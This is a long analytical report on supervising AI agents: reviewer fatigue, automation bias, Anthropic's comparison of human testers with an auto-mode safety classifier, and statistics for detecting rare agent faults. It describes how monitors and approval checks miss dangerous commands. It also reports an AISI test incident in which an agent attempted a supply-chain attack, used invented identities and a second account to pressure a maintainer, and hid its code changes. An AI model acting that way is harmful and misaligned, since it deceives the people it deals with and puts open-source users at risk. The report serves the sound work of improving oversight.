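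*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes that each organisation limit each person's reviews to the number they can sustainably do in a given period, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the system would have to delay work, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules could handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse, while people would still review anything irreversible or unfamiliar.

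This rules out letting people skim, which is the easiest response to overload. It also shows how much work supervision takes before anyone deploys more agents, since a manager who wants twice the output has to find the reviewers for it. The report doesn't recommend a number of agents per person, and a single number would make little sense when a review can take two minutes or two hours.

The limit should be well below a reviewer's full capacity. Someone who can do six reviews an hour should receive no more than four if the organisation wants an average turnaround of 30 minutes. This assumes that ten minutes is enough to review each item properly, so Reid and colleagues suggest tracking more than speed. Their measures include the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, how often reviewers override the agent, and how many seeded errors (known faults deliberately placed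 in the queue) they catch. When reviewers start to skim, the queue gets shorter and approvals per hour go up. A drop in the time spent on each item would reveal the skimming, and the seeded errors would show how many faults reviewers were missing.

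## Do reviewers notice the errors put in front of them?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can look at a faulty change and accept it. Psychologists have studied such misses since the Second World War, mostly among people watching radar screens, X-ray images and cockpit instruments. They describe three separate causes: attention fades during a long watch, people overlook things that rarely appear, and people check a machine less once it has usually been right. Very little of this research involved AI agents. The main exception is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

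### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews searched for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, which he described in 1948. For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and reported any double steps. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more gradually.

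Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated it. Urging people to be especially attentive, as a manager might after a reviewer misses a fault, had no effect.

It is less clear how much of this applies to reviewing agents' work. Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment, whereas a pull request stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection does not decline over time when the signal stays visible. Complexity also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. The National Academies describe experiments in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in detection, although they missed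 signals throughout. In another experiment, people watched three displays at once, and detection began to decline with the first signal.

A trial in breast screening also found a smaller effect than Mackworth's work would predict. In England, two readers examine each woman's X-rays, working through them in batches. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had one reader take the batch in reverse order, so that the two readers would not both be tired when they reached the same cases. In 2016 they reported that this made practically no difference to the number of cancers found among almost 1.2 million women. If the readers' attention faded, it faded too little to matter. Code reviewers may be different, but the 10% that Mackworth's volunteers lost in half an hour isn't enough reason to assume that code reviewers lose as much.

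### Faults that rarely appear

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools, much as an airport screener searches bags for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The rarity of each particular target also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In code review, faults in general may be fairly common while leaked passwords are extremely rare, so a reviewer who catches many ordinary bugs could still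 be bad at catching a leaked password.

Reviewers can look at a fault and miss it because they can't tell it from sound work, or because they suspect something but want more evidence before objecting. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals and novices showed similar shifts.

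This suggests that reviewers could catch more rare faults by objecting more readily, though they would also raise more false alarms. But people may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for rare or common targets. If their title is right, breaks or more varied work might help more than objecting more readily.

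The laboratory figures may also exaggerate the problem. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this mostly means being told that there was nothing to find. People who review agents' code seldom get such prompt feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them. The smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish striking results and leave others unpublished. Some misses in these experiments are probably accidental key presses. After pressing "no" hundreds of times, people press it again before they have finished looking, and they can catch some of these mistakes if allowed to correct their last answer.

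When targets are rare, people can miss more of them the longer they watch. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, people who had only two targets to find in each short block missed 40% of them in the first block and up to 76% by the last. When there were 16 targets per block, misses fell from 29% to about 17% as people got used to the task. With only two targets per block, the miss rate for any single block is a rough estimate, but misses clearly rose when targets were rare and fell when they were frequent.

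As agents improve, their faults become rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. The better agents are still safer if fewer faults get through in total. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches 60% of them, so 8 get through. If better agents reduce the faulty changes to 2 and the catch rate falls to 40%, only 1.2 get through on average. But the reviewer now catches 0.8 faults per 1,000 changes instead of 12, for roughly the same amount of reading.

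### Trusting a machine that is usually right

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on automation bias and on complacency, in which people fail to monitor an automated system.

In the best-known experiment on complacency, from 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed an engine fault, which people were supposed to notice. They caught 33% of the faults it missed when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. The complacency largely disappeared when watching the gauges was their only task. Someone who supervises several agents while doing other work is much more like the participants who had several tasks.

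In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a similar experiment on automation bias. Some students flew a simulated flight with a computer that alerted them to events, and others had only the instruments. The computer failed to announce several events that the instruments plainly showed. Students with the computer missed 41% of these events, while those without it missed 3%.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of this bias, but awareness alone may do little to prevent it.

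Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, objected to the word "complacency". Someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be using their time sensibly, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some failures. A researcher has to work out how often a supervisor should have checked before calling them complacent. This is a good objection, but it concerns whether to blame the supervisor, and the failure gets through either way.

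Relying on a machine also often helps. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but in the 171 results that also covered the AI working alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by itself. The experiments cover many kinds of collaboration, so they don't measure review directly, but they suggest that people have trouble telling when to overrule an AI.

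### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier that checks each action in Claude Code's auto mode on the same commands.

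The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
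| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that the testers would have added little as a backup. Of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, they stopped 6, or 5%. If their catches had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Both checks together would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

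The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fading attention may explain the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, and they might have approved the command at any point.

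The result also fits the other two explanations, because one dangerous prompt after 50 safe ones is a rare target, and 50 sensible requests in a row give reviewers good reason to trust the agent. The experiment cannot separate these causes. Someone deciding whether to rely on approval prompts can use the result without knowing the cause, but someone trying to improve them needs to know which cause dominates. A break, for example, would help with fatigue but do little about misplaced trust.

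### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers had no code of their own to protect, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do harm. A developer whose own files are at stake has more reason to read the prompt. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

The paid testers also lacked a real user's knowledge of what had been asked for, which matters more than motivation. The classifier often has trouble working this out too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post, describes testing the classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example,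 a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The user would know at once whether that was acceptable, but a paid tester on an invented project would have to guess.

So the experiment took away people's main advantage. The March test also gives some evidence that people use that advantage, because some of the 52 cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action. But nobody can calculate a human catch rate from cases chosen that way. The sample is also small, so the classifier's true miss rate on such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

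Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and it had an interest in the outcome. It also chose what to test and what to publish. The commands were "clearly dangerous", which may suit a classifier better than the ambiguous cases in real work. A repeat by outside researchers, with developers working on their own code, would be much more convincing. Even so, the gap is very large. If developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, still less than half of the classifier's rate.

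### False alarms on both sides

The catch rates need to be read alongside false alarm rates, because a checker that refuses every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic did not publish false alarm rates from the experiment for either the testers or the classifier. The closest figures come from other data.

For the March post, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. The classifier has two stages. A quick filter stops anything doubtful, including 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower stage then uses reasoning to check the stopped calls and releases most of them. It also releases some dangerous ones, which raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

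Claude Code users refuse 3% of approval prompts. Nearly all prompts are presumably for safe commands, so users' false alarm rate can't be much above 3%. It may be well below that, because users also refuse safe commands for good reasons, such as having changed their minds.

Suppose agents request 10,000 commands, 10 of which are dangerous. At the published rates, the classifier would stop about 9 of the dangerous commands and block 40 safe ones. People would stop one or two dangerous commands and refuse up to 300 safe ones. On these figures, the classifier did not achieve its high catch rate by blocking nearly everything. Its false alarms also cause fairly little disruption, because the agent usually finds another way to proceed.

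The comparison is rough, though, because it combines data from Anthropic's employees in March with data from paid testers and ordinary users in the summer. Anthropic also strengthened the classifier over those months. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked it with invented examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic's changes reduced the miss rate on those from 12% to 7%. A stricter classifier may also block more safe commands, so it is possible that no single version had both the 89% catch rate and the 0.4% false alarm rate.

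### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this. If 5 in every 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of all prompts, which is more than real users do. Someone who refused 3% of prompts at random, without reading any, would also approve 97%.

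Changes in the approval rate over time are just as hard to interpret. In March, Anthropic put the rate at 93%. The later figure could mean that users had stopped reading the prompts, or that the agents had started making better requests. Testing whether people are paying attention requires knowing which prompts were dangerous, and the experiment provided that information.

The ways users avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. For these users, the classifier adds a check where there was none, which makes it easier to justify. The 97% figure covers only the prompts people have not yet turned off.

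Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

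This evidence is weaker than it looks because users weren't assigned to a mode at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often each kind of session is flagged. If its systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would mean about 6 harmful sessions per 10,000 in manual mode and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode would have no advantage.

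### When people do look closely

The same users who refuse 3% of commands reject 39% of plans. A likely reason, offered by Mitchell and colleagues, is that people make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and do not easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. Approval prompts interrupt the user with technical details, perhaps fifty times a day, while plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about.

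However, users may reject a plan without having caught an error in it. They may have thought of a better approach or explained the task badly. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but Anthropic's experiment did not test whether they would notice a dangerous step in one.

Some engineers save manual checks for the work that most needs them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all of his own code but personally checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' work. Anthropic chose to publish these customer stories, so they are weak evidence of how common the habit is. But they match Anthropic's advice to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems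 by hand.

In the most striking success for a human reviewer, an open-source maintainer refused to approve malicious code from an AI agent during a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave agents a hacking challenge with full internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert the code into a real project and used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it.

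SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code to hide what it had done, argued with Demir in public, and later used a second account to support its own side. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI and began to doubt himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the request.

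Demir's review was very different from clicking through approval prompts, because he spent time on a single change and tested it himself. The code also came from a stranger, which invites more suspicion than code from one's own agent. Even so, two confident messages nearly changed his mind. AISI describes the margin in several cases as narrow and says it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

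AISI's own supervision of the agents was much less successful. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July, after a security system flagged unusual network traffic. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions as they happened. AISI is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a test.

### Can requiring a human check do harm?

Ben Green studies governments' use of algorithms. For a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. He found that they ask people to do something that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. Green argues that the requirement makes matters worse, because it reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a faulty system that it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. When something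 goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the decision instead of on the people who bought or built the system.

Anthropic's experiment shows how this could happen with agents. A company that required approval for every command could truthfully tell its customers that a person had approved each one. But if its staff performed like the testers, they would let through 86% of the dangerous commands.

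The best reply to Green is that bad results from badly arranged oversight don't show that oversight can't work. People in these experiments often had too much to watch, too little information or no reason to expect a fault. Mitchell and colleagues agree that current agent systems wear down the people overseeing them, but they want developers to redesign the systems around what people can do. They propose placing interruptions at the points that matter most and rotating reviewers before their attention fades. Demir's careful investigation and users' greater interest in plans both support their view. A person may also be needed for reasons other than catching errors, such as hearing appeals from people harmed by automated decisions.

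Green's proposal leaves room for all of this. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that its use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of oversight they have planned, and then to submit that case for public approval. He does not ask them to remove people. The disagreement is over what to do while better designs remain mostly untested. Green has the stronger position here, because an organisation that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate has no good grounds for claiming that human review makes its agents safe. It could measure the rate fairly cheaply with seeded errors.

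## How much can a uniform random sample reveal?

Reviewers can read only a small part of what a large group of agents produces, so they need a way to choose which outputs to review. In uniform sampling, software picks outputs at random, with each equally likely to be chosen.

Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 outputs a week and its reviewers have time to check 400. Ten of the outputs contain a serious fault, such as a customer's password left in a public file, but the company doesn't know how many do. Assume for now that the reviewers recognise every fault they see.

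### Common faults and unexpected ones

A sample of 400 works well for common faults. If 2% of outputs contain an ordinary bug, the sample will include about eight buggy outputs. The share of buggy outputs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share in the whole week's work, but it is imprecise. An estimate of 2% from 400 reviews has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 3.4%.

The width of the interval depends on how many outputs the reviewers read, and the total number of outputs barely affects it. Reviewing 400 outputs would measure the fault rate in ten million about as precisely as in 100,000, which makes sampling attractive when output grows faster than the number of reviewers.

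Uniform sampling also doesn't require reviewers to guess where the faults are. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge scored its test conversations on whether it understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. People who read the conversations in full confirmed 30 recurring problems. Half of them were in areas the judge had no category for, such as keeping track of what was in the cart. These reviewers read everything, but a random sample would also have turned up the more frequent problems, whether or not the judge had a category for them.

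### The chance of finding a rare fault

The same sample is nearly useless for finding the ten serious faults. Each output has a 0.4% chance of selection, so the chance of missing all ten faulty outputs is 0.996^10, or about 96%. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore about 4%.

| Faulty outputs among 100,000 | Chance that 400 reviews include at least one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
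|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 33% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 98% | 300 |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | 150 |

The figure of 26,000 comes from solving (1 − n/100,000)^10 = 0.05 for n, the number of reviews. A sample that large is 65 times what the reviewers can manage, and it would still contain only two or three of the ten faults on average.

When the sample of 400 includes one serious fault, the estimated rate is 1 in 400, which implies 250 faults in that week's work. When it includes none, as in most weeks, the estimate is zero. The estimate is unbiased because these results average out to the true figure of ten, but it is never close to ten in any single week. The company would wait about 25 weeks on average to find its first serious fault, and by then the agents would have produced around 250 of them.

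### What a clean sample rules out

Most weeks the reviewers will find no serious faults in the sample, and a manager may be tempted to report that there were none at all. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned of the same temptation among surgeons who claimed that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. The paper recommended a rule that the statistician James Hanley had published in 1983.

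If the true fault rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n reviews is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 400 clean reviews give an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, which is 750 faults in 100,000 outputs. More than that would be surprising, but a much smaller number could still be very bad. If a week's 100,000 outputs included 300 serious faults, a random sample of 400 would still miss all of them 30% of the time.

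Meta uses samples to measure how often people see posts that break its rules. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that for the rarest violations the samples contain too few cases to estimate a rate, so the company reports only an upper limit. It also warns that small changes in that limit between reports may not reflect any real change.

Combining weeks lowers the limit. A year of clean samples amounts to 20,800 reviews, which would put the limit at about 14 serious faults a week. But this assumes the system stayed the same all year. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to make its models less wordy, found that in combination with other changes it hurt their coding, and withdrew it four days later. Clean samples from March would not have shown how the models performed during those four days.

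### Correcting for what reviewers miss

Reviewers miss some faults. If they catch a share c of faults and raise no false alarms, they observe a fault rate of c × p. In the earlier pull-request example, reviewers caught 60% of faults, so they observed a rate of 1.2% when the true rate was 2%. Dividing 1.2% by 0.6 recovers the true rate.

Reviewers who miss faults also make a sample less likely to reveal a serious one. Each serious fault has a 0.4% chance of being sampled and a 60% chance of being noticed if it is, so the chance of catching it is 0.24%. The chance of finding at least one of the ten drops from 4% to 2.4%, and raising it to 95% would take about 43,000 reviews. The upper limit on the fault rate after a clean sample becomes 3/(n × c), where n is the sample size and c is the share of faults that reviewers catch. That is 1,250 faults in the 100,000 outputs instead of 750. If the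 reviewers did no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the limit would be about 5,500. At that rate, reviewers who read all 100,000 outputs would still have a 23% chance of catching none of the ten.

False alarms make the correction more delicate. If the reviewer rejects a share f of sound outputs, the observed rate r includes both kinds of rejection, and the true rate is:

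p = (r − f) / (c − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to AI judges. For the reviewer who rejected 61 of 1,000 pull requests, with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, it gives (0.061 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or the correct fault rate of 2%. But if the company had mistakenly measured the false alarm rate as 4%, the same 61 rejections would imply a fault rate of 3.75%, and at 6% they would imply 0.2%. When faults are rare, it is safer to have someone confirm each rejection, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the catch rate to estimate.

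The catch rate is uncertain too. A reviewer who finds 12 of 20 seeded errors may have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so an observed fault rate of 1.2% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 3.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. In one of its examples, where an AI judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, it takes about 200 human-labelled answers to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points, even with unlimited AI judgements. An interval of that width could be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but it is far too wide for measuring faults that occur once in 10,000 outputs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge can barely tell good work from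 bad, because c − f is then close to zero.

A single catch rate can also hide large differences between faults. If the 60% comes from reviewers catching every obvious fault and missing every subtle one, and the ten serious faults are all subtle, reviewers will find none of the ten.

When an automatic check flags nothing, dividing its count by its catch rate can't correct for the defects it missed, because the result is still zero. In a batch of 100 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, people confirmed 23 defects, but the automatic check meant to stop bad versions from shipping flagged none of the conversations. The rule of three, applied to the 23 missed defects, shows only that the check's catch rate was probably below 13%. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to how the software's parts were connected. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI judge had noted a possible bug in 125,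 but the automatic check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules, so the notes never reached it.

### Faults that arrive together

Agents that share a model or a prompt tend to fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had copies of the same model judge situations in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that all the copies were wrong at once far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that failures also cluster within tasks. Of 15 models, 12 tended either to pass every check on a task or to fail at least four.

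Clustering doesn't change the 4% figure if the software draws outputs one at a time, because ten faults are equally hard to find whether they came from ten agents or one. It does matter if reviewers take outputs in groups, which is tempting because they have to learn the background only once per group. Suppose they read 20 random batches of 20 outputs each, and all ten serious faults are in one batch. The chance of choosing that batch is 20 in 5,000, or 0.4%, so reviewers are a tenth as likely to find any faults as they would be if the software drew outputs one at a time. The average number found stays the same, because reviewers who do choose that batch will find all ten.

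The rule of three suffers more. If one bad instruction can spoil every output in a batch, 20 clean batches count as 20 observations and not as 400. Up to about 14% of all batches could then be bad, which would mean 14,000 faulty outputs instead of 750. In less extreme cases, statisticians calculate an effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs in a batch, and ρ measures how alike those outputs are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always fail together. If ρ is only 0.1, the 400 reviews give about as much information as 138 reviews of unrelated outputs.

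The confidence interval has to account for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of 82 scientific papers. It recalculated its estimates 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of single comments. A company could resample whole batches, agents or days in the same way.

Faults can also cluster in time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began sending some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. It initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, but InfoQ (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If every affected request had produced a recognisable fault, 400 reviews in a week at the 0.8% rate would have had a 96% chance of including one. Uniform sampling is good at finding a shared problem this widespread, but it is much more likely to miss a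 short burst. In the example company, one hour at 16% would spoil about 95 outputs, and the weekly sample would miss all of them about two-thirds of the time.

Reviewers can also miss the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A simple model in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) shows how this limits the value of extra AI reviewers. With probability ρ, all the reviewers give the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. If each misses 40% of faults and ρ is 0.5, two reviewers will both miss 28% of faults. Adding more reviewers cannot bring that figure below 20%, because half the time they all give the same verdict, which misses the fault 40% of the time.

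### Lessons from factory inspection

Much of this arithmetic comes from factory inspection. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) showed how to decide whether to accept a lot, a group of similar items, after inspecting only some of them. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used this approach to test bullets during the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

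Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, balance two risks. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot whose defect rate is at the buyer's limit. The producer's risk is the chance that a lot of normal quality fails, in which case someone has to inspect the rest of it. In one of their examples, each lot contains 1,000 pieces, the limit is 3% defective and the consumer's risk is 10%. An inspector could check 75 pieces and allow no defects, or check 170 and allow two. If normal production is 0.45% defective, 28.7% of lots fail with the smaller sample, and the extra inspection brings the average to 340 pieces per lot. Only 4.2% fail with the larger sample, so the average is lower, at 205 pieces, even though the inspector checks more at the start.

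The rule of three follows from the same calculation, with no defects in the sample and a 5% risk instead of 10%. But a week of agents' work is poorly suited to being treated as a lot. Dodge and Romig wanted the pieces in a lot to come from the same essential conditions, whereas agents do many kinds of task and their models and prompts change. The tables also assume that inspectors never overlook a defect. When a lot fails, the inspector checks everything that remains. The example company would have to read another 99,600 outputs, many of which may already have taken effect.

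Acceptance sampling is meant for deciding what to do with a batch, not for estimating its quality. Dodge and Romig also cautioned that sampling may be unsuitable for vital characteristics when inspecting every piece is feasible. Their most useful lesson for supervising agents is to decide, before anyone has a reason to explain faults away, how many faults in a sample will trigger a wider search or a pause.

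### Adding AI judgements to a human sample

An AI judge can read all 100,000 outputs, but its errors will bias the result. Prediction-powered inference uses a small human-labelled sample to correct them. The estimate is:

AI's fault rate across all outputs + average of (human verdict − AI verdict) in the sample

Each verdict is 1 for faulty and 0 for sound. Suppose the AI judge marks 1.9% of the 100,000 outputs as faulty. People check a random sample of 400 and find eight faulty outputs. The judge caught six of these, missed two and wrongly marked one sound output as faulty. The correction is (2 − 1)/400, or 0.25 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 1.9% gives an estimate of 2.15%.

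The human reviews alone would give an estimate of 2%, with a margin of about 1.4 points either way. Adding the AI's judgements cuts the margin to about 0.85 points, which would otherwise take around 1,050 human reviews. The margin shrinks because the AI and the human reviewers rarely disagree, and only their disagreements add uncertainty. Since there are just three disagreements, the 0.85-point margin is itself approximate.

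*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method under this name and showed on real data that skipping the correction produced intervals that missed the true value. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. A later version of prediction-powered inference gives a poor AI judge's verdicts little weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms that verdicts carrying no information do not change the number of human labels needed.

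*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for using the method. The human-labelled outputs must come from the same population as the rest, so a company can't use 400 that customers complained about. It also can't train the AI judge on the labels it uses for the correction, because the judge will then look better than it is. When a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) broke this second condition, with 10% of the data labelled, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 58% of the time. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt until the judge agrees with 400 human verdicts risks the same problem, and needs a fresh labelled sample to measure the result.

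Comparing agents requires a separate correction for each one. If the judge is more lenient towards one agent than another, a single correction for both leaves that bias in place, and Mozer shows that more human labels will not remove it.

The method also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If people catch only 60% of faults, it estimates the rate they would have reported had they read everything, and the company still has to correct for the 40% they miss. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach at Pinterest, which sends a random portion of its AI labels to people and tracks the AI's error rates, but prefers not to adjust its main figure for them.

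The rates of rare faults remain difficult to estimate. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labeled, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.1% of the time, both for plain uniform sampling and for prediction-powered inference. For methods that let the AI choose which transactions to label, the figure was only 63% to 82%. On average, a sample of that size would include between five and six frauds, whereas the example company's sample includes 0.04 serious faults.

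Suppose the company's AI judge finds four of the ten serious faults and raises no false alarms. The 400 human reviews have only a 2.4% chance of including any of the six it missed. Nearly every week, people and the judge will agree on all 400 outputs, the correction will be zero, and the formula will give an estimate of four faults with a margin of error of zero.

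## What is gained and lost by reviewing high-consequence outputs more often?

A uniform sample gives a corrected typo the same chance of review as a change to the code that stores customers' passwords. Consequence-weighted sampling also chooses outputs at random, but is more likely to choose those that could do more harm. Anthropic, for example, monitors some kinds of internal agent activity at higher rates than others. The company with 100,000 outputs a week, 400 reviews and ten serious faults could find far more of those faults this way if it knows roughly which outputs are likely to contain them.

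### Sorting outputs by consequence

An output's consequence is the harm it could do if it were faulty. It depends on severity (how bad the harm would be for each person or system affected), reversibility (whether anyone could undo the harm) and reach (how many people or systems it would affect).

| Output | Severity | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in internal notes | Very low | Yes | One team | Ordinary |
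| $40 refund | Low | With some effort | One customer | Ordinary |
| New discount rule for the shop | Low per order | Mostly | Every order | High-consequence |
| Change to the login code | High | The code, but not any theft of data | Every customer | High-consequence |

A small decision can be important if it applies to many records. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used software to classify the stated purposes of grants to US universities. Many grants used the same wording, so one decision about the word "Education" determined the classification of 45,082 records worth $13.9 billion.

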